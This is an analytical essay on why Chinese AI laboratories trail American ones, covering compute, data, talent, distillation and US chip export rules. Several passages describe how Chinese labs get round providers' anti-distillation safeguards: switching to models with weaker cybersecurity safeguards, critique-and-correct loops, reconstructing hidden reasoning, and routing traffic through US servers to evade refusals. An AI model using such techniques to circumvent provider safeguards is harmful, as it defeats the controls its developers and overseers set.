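Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as many arithmetic operations as training Kimi K2.5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ versus 5.8 × 10²⁴), although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, so a laboratory with a tenth as much can also test fewer ideas.

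Estimates of China's total compute are rough. Researchers express it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could do the same number of operations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and reached about 2.8 million in the spring of 2026. A colleague's estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, was nearly the same (ChinaTalk). The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of the chips are running at any moment. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. By the autumn, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter chip controls, had put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews. IFP expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65%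 of it from chips designed in the United States.

Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world (Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*). It measured the Huawei site's cooling equipment on satellite images to work out how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much electricity it could use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The estimated power demand of 286 megawatts falls between the capacity of the site's backup generators (230) and that of its substation (304), which makes the estimate more credible.

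Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, holds less than 2% of IFP's national total, so a laboratory that needs many chips in one place is worse off than the total suggests. Counting in H100 equivalents also overstates how useful Huawei's chips are for training. The 910C has about 76% of an H100's performance by Huawei's own figures, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* judged it slightly worse for training than Nvidia's weakened H20.

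China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that doesn't make up for its less efficient chips. Nvidia's latest processors do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as Huawei's, so a Chinese site using Huawei chips would have about 40% of the compute of an American site with the same power supply. American companies also invest much more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and China's four main ones about $102 billion.

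By IFP's estimates, the American lead is shorter than the advantage in compute would predict. IFP calculated that this advantage, which it put at 16 to 1 in training compute, should produce a lead of about 13 months. That would be right if better chips and better methods together made American laboratories 16 times as effective every 13 months. But IFP put the actual lead at about 6.5 months, so something else has been narrowing the gap.

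### Algorithms and engineering

Chinese laboratories have had good reason to save compute, and they have published some influential ways to do so. Kimi K3 consists of 896 specialised sub-networks but uses only 16 for each request. It also has two new components that help information persist across its layers. Moonshot said that these changes let K3 turn compute and data into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did (The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*).

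The figure comes from Moonshot and compares K3 with an older Moonshot model. To narrow the gap, Moonshot would have to improve its methods faster than Anthropic or OpenAI improve theirs. Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with little compute do this, because testing a new method takes compute, and some of the best methods give larger savings in larger training runs. American laboratories can also read Moonshot's technical report, but they publish much less about their own methods.

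K3's size may explain more. Mowshowitz noted that K3 was the largest open-weight model yet and that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He wasn't sure it was much better than expected for a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Laboratories can copy each other's ideas as well as their models' outputs. After OpenAI showed with o1 that long reasoning worked, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Copying ideas probably helps a follower more than a leader, because the follower can skip the ideas that failed. But it still has to work out the unpublished details and run its own training, which might take three months, and by then the leader has made further progress. One would therefore expect a competent laboratory that copies only published ideas to be several months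 behind.

### Data

Chinese developers probably have less data than American ones for training general-purpose models, although outsiders often assume they have more because China has 1.4 billion people and limited privacy. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web and that platforms such as WeChat block competitors' crawlers. Labs in both countries therefore pretrain on much the same material, most of it Western.

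The larger difference is in the specialised examples and practice tasks used for post-training. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026. Kevin Xu visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and found no counterpart to the data suppliers that American laboratories use. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and given up because the quality was poor (Interconnected).

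Xu sees this shortage as the main reason some laboratories distil. He also thinks the shortage is fairly easy to fix, because writing training examples takes little capital and suppliers will appear if laboratories pay for the examples. Data from users may be harder to replace. Nathan Lambert thinks closed American laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from customers (Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026)). Laboratories that give their weights away get less of this feedback.

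### Talent

Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones because they have skilled researchers, but there is little sign that China has more of them than the United States. Qian reports that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still doing so in 2025. Some prominent people have moved from the United States to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

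Estimates of the difference in pay vary widely. Qian says Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Lambert, who has built models, thinks the two countries' laboratories have very similar access to talent. But researchers at Chinese laboratories have fewer chips to test ideas on, so part of any difference in what researchers achieve is due to compute.

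### How much does distillation explain?

American officials attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation. An unnamed US official called it the main reason the gap narrowed, and the joint advisory of September 2026 called it the core of how six Chinese companies developed AI. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The unnamed official assumed that the gap had narrowed, which is true by Raschka's and AISI's measures but not by Epoch AI's or CAISI's.

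Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through distillation and gaps in the export controls, and that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off both. IFP estimates that distillation alone has erased about half of the 13-month lead that American compute should have produced.

That half equals the difference between the 13 months IFP expected and the 6.5 it observed, so I suspect IFP got the figure by subtraction. If so, it attributed to distillation everything that compute doesn't explain, including copied ideas, clever engineering and practice on public benchmarks. I know of no reason to think those effects are small, so I would treat half as an upper limit.

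A fourfold saving in compute would have the same effect, because 6.5 months is half of 13 and four is the square root of 16. Epoch AI tentatively guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times", based on small models and OpenAI's own "mini" versions. The two estimates are compatible, but neither uses evidence from a Chinese flagship model.

Lambert, Beren Millidge and Xu all think that distillation is useful but oversold. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude by February 2026. He thought this was enough to improve their post-training meaningfully but was not a crucial factor, partly because most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts. Millidge adds that another model's answers can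 even do harm during reinforcement learning. His company also distils, so he has an interest in defending the practice, while the officials have an interest in justifying sanctions.

The numbers have grown since Lambert wrote. Anthropic has attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens if each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000, as Lambert assumed. His own team fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens. But a developer can transfer much of a model's reasoning with about 4 billion, so the extra trillions may have added little.

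Alibaba's total is harder to reconcile with Xu's claim that independent laboratories need distillation more than large platforms do, because Alibaba is a platform and the largest collector Anthropic has named. Xu could still be right, since a company may collect cheap data it doesn't need, but he can no longer cite the platforms' absence from Anthropic's accusations as evidence.

ByteDance is better evidence for his view. Anonymous insiders say it has refused to train on rivals' outputs since 2023, yet it had the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. If they are right, a platform with plenty of money and data can get close to the frontier, at least in users' opinion, without distilling. In December, however, a manager of ByteDance's model team still saw a fairly large gap.

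Kimi K3's weak spots are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested that the model's poor results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be signs of distillation. American providers block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would get few examples of hacking. But the providers answer mathematical questions freely, so blocked requests don't explain the poor mathematics results. A laboratory that had not trained its model for hacking would also get the same poor result in cybersecurity.

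### What would separate these views

The most useful evidence would come from tracking Chinese models after their developers lose access to American outputs. If IFP is right and the compute ratio stays the same, the lag should grow from about 6.5 months towards 13. If Lambert and Millidge are right, it should grow only a little. If Xu is right, the setback should be temporary, and worse for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai than for Alibaba and ByteDance.

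Anthropic says it has cut what distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, but models released in November 2026 could still draw on data collected earlier. Developers can also distill Gemini or open-weight models. Washington tightened the rules on overseas chips in the same month, so a longer lag in 2027 could come from either those rules or reduced access to Anthropic's models.

Comparing Chinese laboratories with one another would partly solve this problem. Chip rules affect all of them, while a block on distillation should hardly affect ByteDance if it really doesn't distil. If Moonshot and Z.ai fell behind ByteDance on private tests after the block, distillation would be the more likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because ByteDance can afford more chips. The evidence would be stronger if the two fell behind mainly in agentic coding, which the campaigns targeted heavily, and not in competition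 mathematics, where a model can learn by checking its own answers.

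## Have the restrictions slowed Chinese developers?

The restrictions have probably slowed Chinese developers, but the evidence is thin and most of it dates from November 2026. That month, people close to Chinese laboratories told reporters that one flagship model was late and that another might be. They blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation, which had tightened since September, and a new Commerce Department rule on rented chips. Nobody has measured how much of the first model's delay either restriction caused.

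### Z.ai's missed date and Moonshot's forecast

The most direct account is a Reuters report from 26 November. In the version carried by The Business Times, two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. Z.ai had then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new limits on overseas computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

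The chip rule can't explain why Z.ai missed its November target, because it took effect on November 19, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished. Reuters's source cited the rule only as a reason for a further delay into 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributed Z.ai's changed schedule to reduced access to chips without distinguishing between the two delays.

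Moonshot has kept to its schedule, releasing major models at six-month intervals, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows the company's operations said Moonshot expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, because the capacity available in China would not make up for the loss. Kimi K4 could then be delayed until about the middle of 2027. These details come from the full Reuters story, which Boursorama published in French as *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*.

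A second person told Reuters that the safeguards had already slowed Moonshot. As it became harder to collect data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the company began extracting it from those of Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive sources. Google, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### DeepSeek's estimate

The Information had published a similar story a day earlier, based on interviews with researchers at Chinese AI companies, founders of training-data start-ups and investors. According to a summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS, one source said DeepSeek's researchers had estimated that the gap with the best American models would grow from between three and six months to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, dates the estimate to October, before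 the chip rule, so it probably describes only the effect of blocking distillation.

The Information's sources also said that, as a safeguard, an American model may give a shallower answer to a question that looks like distillation, or the provider may pass the question to a weaker model. They said some OpenAI models give worse answers to an account that sends too many questions in an hour. One researcher suspected that the newest models leave a fingerprint in their answers by choosing natural but statistically uncommon words. Employees said it was becoming almost impossible to obtain a leading model's full reasoning.

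Chinese companies have kept their distillation teams and are trying other methods. In one, the American model and the company's own model answer the same question. The American model then points out faults in the other answer and suggests corrections, and the company repeats the process. This method doesn't require access to the American model's hidden reasoning, but it does require an American model that will review the answers.

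A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information "we're finished" and said many colleagues wanted to leave AI training for other work. These comments are evidence of low morale, but not of how far any model has fallen behind.

All of this comes from unnamed insiders, with only one or two behind each important claim. Later articles mostly repeat the two reports, so they add little confirmation. A source whose company is late with a model may prefer to blame Washington, and one who wants the rule softened may exaggerate the damage. The claim about Moonshot is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's public position. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

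### The November rule on rented chips

Since October 2022, Chinese companies have been unable to buy Nvidia's best chips legally, but they could still rent time on them in other countries. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred shipments to third countries that were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered chips in a data centre that sold their computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said a new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

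The rule applies when a data centre outside the United States provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed country. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

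Suppose a Norwegian data centre has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese laboratory, which is below the threshold. If the laboratory rents 500 more, the operator needs an American licence, even though the chips have not moved. The Singapore address makes no difference because the parent company is Chinese. The rule also counts "linked data centers" together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so splitting the thousand chips between two sites that share work over a network would not avoid the licence requirement.

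A company that ships chips must apply for the licence if it knows they are going to such a data centre, and an owner or operator must apply if it starts using existing chips this way. The Chinese customer does not have to apply. Exporters must also check who owns the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

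Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain permission. BIS guidance of 1 December set a deadline of 17 February 2027, and the bureau will consider requests individually, VOA reported. But some operators may drop Chinese customers sooner. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, and in *New AI Export Controls* (2026), Dechert expects existing arrangements to be a priority for review. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's reading of the older rules open to challenge, but operators that depend on Nvidia for their next shipment may not want to challenge it.

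The threshold leaves room for experiments, but not for training a flagship on a normal schedule. At 16 bits, 12 million units come to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that in practice. Epoch AI estimated that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train:

5.8 × 10²⁴ / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 224 days

That is more than seven months for a model Moonshot released in January 2026, with no computing power left over for experiments. A laboratory could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to use them for a single pretraining run, because the chips in such a run must exchange data constantly.

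The rule exempts non-generative commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The exemption helps companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance keep their older businesses running, but it does not help a laboratory that only trains language models.

The market shows early signs of having reacted. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, The Information reported. Asian data centres have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, although rents also fall for other reasons. Moonshot has been trying to rent more in Europe, but that will not by itself get around the rule,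 because the threshold applies worldwide. Renting there avoids only the extra licences that the United States now requires for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### Post-training now, pretraining later

The two restrictions should slow different stages of development. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that safeguards against distillation would slow developers sooner, because they interfere with the post-training behind intermediate releases. Losing remote computing would mainly affect the large pretraining runs that flagship models need, so most of its effect should appear later.

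The releases of November 2026 don't neatly fit Chan's argument. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which came mostly from more post-training, at the start of the month. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on the 23rd. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Intermediate releases like these should have suffered first, but the late model was GLM-5.5, a flagship of about 3 trillion parameters. Chan may still be right, because a flagship needs post-training too, and both intermediate models could have used answers that their developers collected before September.

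Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba are the most exposed to the chip rule because they rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. The Information reported, according to Cornelißen's summary, that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Constantin (2026) noted in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Z.ai has begun using its own data centre with domestic processors. But if the rule could delay GLM-5.5 by months, Z.ai evidently still depends partly on overseas computing.

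### What a longer release interval does to the gap

Suppose that every model a laboratory releases is as good as the best American model of L months earlier. American developers keep improving their models, so the laboratory's lag grows by a month every month until its next release. If its releases are T months apart, the lag rises from L to L + T, and the average is

L + T/2

| | Release every 6 months | Release every 12 months |
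|---|---|---|
| Lag on release day | L | L |
| Average lag | L + 3 | L + 6 |
| Lag just before the next release | L + 6 | L + 12 |

By Sebastian Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. If that lag grows by a day each day until the next release, Moonshot's average lag would rise from about five months to eight if it released models once a year instead of twice.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general measure of ability, had been rising by about 14 points a year. Three months of progress is therefore about 3.5 points, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Just before each new release, the difference between the two schedules would be six months, or about 7 points.

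This calculation assumes that Moonshot's new models would be as close to the frontier at release as before, which they might not be with less computing power. If K4 were five months behind at release instead of two, a yearly schedule would give an average lag of 11 months. But Moonshot can improve its models between flagships, as it did with K3.1 Pro. An intermediate model released halfway through the year, and just as close to the frontier, would bring the average down to L + 3. Moonshot would then have lost a flagship release without falling further behind on average. Whether it can do that depends on its post-training, which the safeguards against distillation are supposed to slow.

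### Other explanations for the delays

GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4. A laboratory that scales up this much can expect hardware failures, unstable training and disappointing results, whatever American companies do. Reuters's source said the safeguards were only part of the reason for the delay, and did not say how large a part.

A growing gap between Chinese and American models wouldn't prove that Chinese developers had slowed down, because the gap would also grow if American developers sped up and Chinese developers kept their pace. Tom's Hardware blamed the recent fall of Chinese models in the Artificial Analysis ranking partly on a jump in ability among Western laboratories and partly on changes to the tests.

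Developers can also switch to another American model. Anthropic found that before the release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers used public databases of software flaws to write hacking challenges and wanted an American model to solve them. They first tried Fable but eventually gave up on it because its cybersecurity safeguards made the answers less useful. They then switched to another American laboratory's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

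Anthropic's account is good evidence that a safeguard can protect a particular model, but weaker evidence that this protection held Z.ai back. GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's October comparison of cybersecurity skills. It might have done better with Fable's answers, but the other models were evidently useful enough for Z.ai to continue.

The crackdown had not ended access by the autumn either. OpenAI traced a significant part of one campaign to people linked to Moonshot and said that by 28 July it had fully disrupted the network of more than 15,000 users. But in late October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used GPT-6 Astra's outputs extensively to train their latest models (Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*).

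Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, as "early evidence", a 90% to 99% reduction in the data distillers obtain. A cut that large would affect some developers much more than others. If it applied equally to everyone, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over three months would fall to between 1.5 and 15 million, still enough for at least one typical fine-tuning dataset. Z.ai's 3.4 million would fall to between 34,000 and 340,000, too few for one, although a smaller set of well-chosen examples can still be useful. The shortfall may be one reason Z.ai's sources complained about the safeguards.

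Losing reasoning traces could matter more than losing volume. OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. But researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

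### Chips or model access?

The safeguards tightened from September, and the chip rule followed in November. A flagship model takes months to train, so both restrictions will have affected any released in 2027. Its developer may not know which one hindered it more, and outsiders will know less than the developer does.

The think tank IFP calculated that 16 times as much compute gives a lead of about 13 months, which would make each doubling worth a little over three months. By this rough estimate, if the rule halved a Chinese laboratory's compute, the laboratory would eventually fall about three months further behind.

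IFP calibrated its 6.5-month estimate for distillation on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1, according to ChinaTalk, which calls the evidence scarce. The estimate is therefore more than the remainder that compute didn't explain. DeepSeek's researchers expected to lose three to six months if distillation stopped completely. If these estimates are right, a complete end to distillation would set back a typical laboratory at least as much as losing half its compute. But American companies have not stopped distillation completely, and a laboratory that rents nearly all its chips abroad could lose well over half its compute.

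Chinese developers have other American inputs that neither restriction removes. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips, training environments bought from suppliers, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and help from American models with development work. A laboratory that loses access to Claude may buy more training environments instead. A small slowdown would therefore not prove that distillation was unimportant, because the laboratory might have paid to replace it.

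The best way to separate the two effects is to compare developers that depend on them to different degrees.

| Developer | Dependence on Nvidia chips abroad | Claude exchanges Anthropic attributed to it, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | High | 23 million |
| Alibaba | High | 151 million |
| DeepSeek | Lower, works with Huawei | 12.1 million (in 14 days) |
| Z.ai | Lower, has a data centre with Chinese chips | 3.4 million (in 17 days) |
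| ByteDance | Unclear | None reported |

Moonshot and DeepSeek both collected Claude's answers, but Moonshot depends more on rented chips. If Moonshot falls further behind than DeepSeek, the chip rule is the more likely cause. Comparing DeepSeek with ByteDance, which reportedly does not distil, would help isolate the effect of model access. Suppose that by the end of 2027 the lag has grown by seven months at Moonshot, four at DeepSeek and one at ByteDance. On a simple reading, three of Moonshot's seven months would be due to chips, three to model access and one to something that affected all three companies, such as faster American progress.

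That reading is too simple because the companies differ in other ways. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's processors, which could itself cause delays, and ByteDance may also lose access to chips abroad. A comparison with a developer outside China would help. The French company Mistral also publishes the weights of large models, and the rule doesn't restrict its access to chips. If Mistral fell behind by as much as the Chinese laboratories, the restrictions would be a poor explanation for the gap.

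The different timing of the two restrictions could help separate their effects. The safeguards have been tighter since September, but existing overseas data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain their licences, so many Chinese developers may keep most of their rented chips until then. If models released in those months show weak post-training, the cause is more likely to be lost access to American outputs than lost chips. Moonshot is a poor test case because it has already given up its Indonesian contract. Z.ai would be a better one, especially if it publishes GLM-5.5 with enough detail to show when pretraining ended and how long the later stages took.

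## Do the restrictions push Chinese companies to build their own models and chips?

American restrictions have helped push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. They have probably also moved some customers and engineers to Chinese models and coding tools, most of which already existed. There is little evidence that the restrictions caused Chinese developers to start building models or to give the weights away.

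### When a substitute is worth building

A Chinese company that may lose access to an American model has a reason to pay for a replacement. But losing access can also make the replacement more expensive to build, because developers use American models to write code, produce training examples and grade answers.

A simple rule helps to separate the two effects. A firm builds its own version when

B < A + pL

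where B is the cost of building, A is the cost of access, p is the chance of losing access and L is the loss if that happens. Suppose building costs 30, access costs 10 and a sudden cut-off would cost the firm 100 in broken products and lost customers. The firm builds once it puts the chance of a cut-off above 20%.

Because p is the firm's own estimate, a threat can change its behaviour before anyone carries it out. If a new rule raises the estimate from 10% to 30%, the expected cost of relying on access rises from 20 to 40. The firm then chooses to build, at a cost of 30, even if the provider never closes its account. The export order of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, but it gave every foreign company that relied on an American model a reason to raise its estimate.

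Companies can also discount the threat of a cut-off if nobody carries it out. OpenAI had long left China off its list of supported countries but enforced this lightly, and Chinese start-ups built products on its API. They evidently thought a cut-off was unlikely, until OpenAI blocked them in July 2024.

Building a replacement can cost more after a firm loses access to American models. Suppose the replacement would earn the firm 40, and costs 30 to build with American coding agents and training data but 50 without them. It is then worth building before the cut-off but not after. The threat of a cut-off therefore encourages building most while the firm can still use the American model to help.

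### What earlier export controls did

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how Chinese firms responded to American restrictions on other technology. A 2007 rule required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew the goods were destined for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 from the final version, so the researchers could compare firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

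Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5% at the affected firms. Relative to the comparison group, their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products filed more than four times as many patents related to them, though from a base of only about 0.02 a year per firm. The rise in research spending is the least certain result, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers matched each firm with a very similar one. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%, so the extra research did not fully make up for their losses.

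*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that a firm's patent applications fell by 9.9% after it was added to the Entity List, or by 14.0% when weighted by citations. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. But Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that listing stimulated innovation in the listed firms, so the effect on these firms is unsettled.

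Studies agree more about the targeted firms' suppliers. Han, Jiang and Mei found in 2024 that American sanctions hurt the targeted firms and their customers, while Chinese firms further up the supply chain became more productive and more inventive. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents among firms whose technology the sanctioned fields use. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. Their Chinese customers quickly formed relationships with suppliers in China, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*.

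These results suggest that the restrictions affect AI companies differently. Huawei sells a substitute for Nvidia's chips, so it resembles the suppliers that gained. A start-up that uses Claude as a component loses a product that a Chinese supplier may be able to replace. But a laboratory that uses Claude to grade answers, write code and produce training data loses something closer to an American collaborator, and in the World Bank study the firms with American collaborators fell back.

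Patents are an imperfect guide here. They measure what firms choose to file, and a developer may keep its best training methods secret.

### The study of chip controls and open models

The most relevant study of AI itself is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). It examines whether American restrictions made Chinese developers turn to open models, which nobody can withdraw. It combines policy documents, model releases, scientific papers and patents with records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

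Their main test counts forks. A programmer forks a project by copying it into a personal account, usually to run it or change it. The researchers counted weekly forks within five weeks of four American policy events:

- the CHIPS Act of 9 August 2022
- the first broad chip controls, on 7 October 2022
- the tighter controls of 17 October 2023
- a further revision on 2 December 2024

The study compared Chinese developers with American ones, and projects related to language models with other software. The second comparison should control for changes that affected programming in general.

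Compared with the week before an event, the average language-model project gained 0.143 more forks a week from Chinese developers and 0.012 more from American ones. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, and it was largest around the chip controls.

Jin and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for methods that save computing power, such as compressing a model or fine-tuning only a few of its parameters. After the October 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on these methods rose relative to the number of American ones.

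This is weak evidence of cause, mainly because the researchers did not know where the developers were and guessed from the time of day. They assigned forks made before 6 p.m. to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study did too, its "Chinese" group includes forks from nearly the whole European working day and from the morning on the American east coast.

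The choice of events is also a problem. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking, and both it and the first chip controls came before ChatGPT, when far fewer programmers were interested in language models. The last window includes the release of DeepSeek V3. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), that model put China's best open models ahead of America's on Arena's user ratings. It would have attracted interest whatever Washington had done that month. Only the October 2023 event avoids these problems.

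A simpler weakness in the evidence from papers is that the researchers compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's output. Chinese AI research was growing faster overall, so China would probably have gained on the United States in these subjects even if its researchers' priorities had stayed the same.

None of the four events restricted access to American models, either. A Chinese programmer who copied the code for Meta's Llama counts towards the result as much as one who copied Qwen's, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers used American open models extensively. The study therefore shows that interest in open models rose around the time of chip controls, which is consistent with the substitution argument, but not that a company that loses GPT or Claude builds its own model. Jin and colleagues describe the changes only as "associated" with American policy.

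### Free tokens for OpenAI's customers

OpenAI's block in 2024 is a more direct test because it cut off access to a model without affecting the supply of chips. Chinese providers began competing for the affected customers within a day of OpenAI's emails.

Baidu offered customers 50 million free tokens for its Ernie 3.5 model, plus as many as they had been using at OpenAI, and free software for switching. The company 01.AI offered its API at half price (Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*). Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens, and Zhipu, now Z.ai, offered 150 million (Dong, 2024, *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers*). At 4,000 tokens per answer, Zhipu's offer would cover about 37,500 answers, enough for a start-up to test its product and serve its first customers.

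Such offers make switching to a Chinese model worthwhile even when the risk of losing access is much lower. Suppose that switching costs a start-up 20, while staying with OpenAI costs 10 and a cut-off would cost another 100. The start-up switches if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 10%. If free tokens and technical help lower the cost of switching from 20 to 12, it switches if it thinks the chance is above 2%.

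Zhipu also used the block as a selling point. It told developers that its "entirely self-developed technology" gave them security and control, according to Daily Sabah's *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions* (2024).

The providers had already begun a price war, as Dong noted, so customers might have received some of these discounts anyway. There are no figures for how many customers moved, and large companies could keep buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft. The offers do show that several Chinese models were ready for sale when the block was announced. The block gave their makers a chance to gain customers, but it can't be why they built the models.

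### Coding tools at Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba's engineers had a domestic alternative to Claude Code, the company's own Qoder, well before they had to use it. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, but Alibaba did not ban Claude Code until July 2026, after developers found that it contained a hidden check for users in China. Alibaba then classified Claude Code as high-risk software (Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations*) and told employees to use Qoder instead, according to a person familiar with the order (AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026)).

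The ten-month delay suggests that Anthropic's refusal was not enough to make Alibaba's engineers switch. A source cited in People Matters' *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Claude Code* said individual programmers could get around the refusal by sending their traffic through a server in the United States. The hidden check may have made Alibaba worry that Claude Code might be reporting on its users, in addition to the risk that it might stop working.

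ByteDance released its own coding program, Trae, eight months before Anthropic's rule. After losing access to Claude, the company kept selling Trae's overseas edition with other models. But in 2026 it was still paying for its engineers' personal Claude subscriptions.

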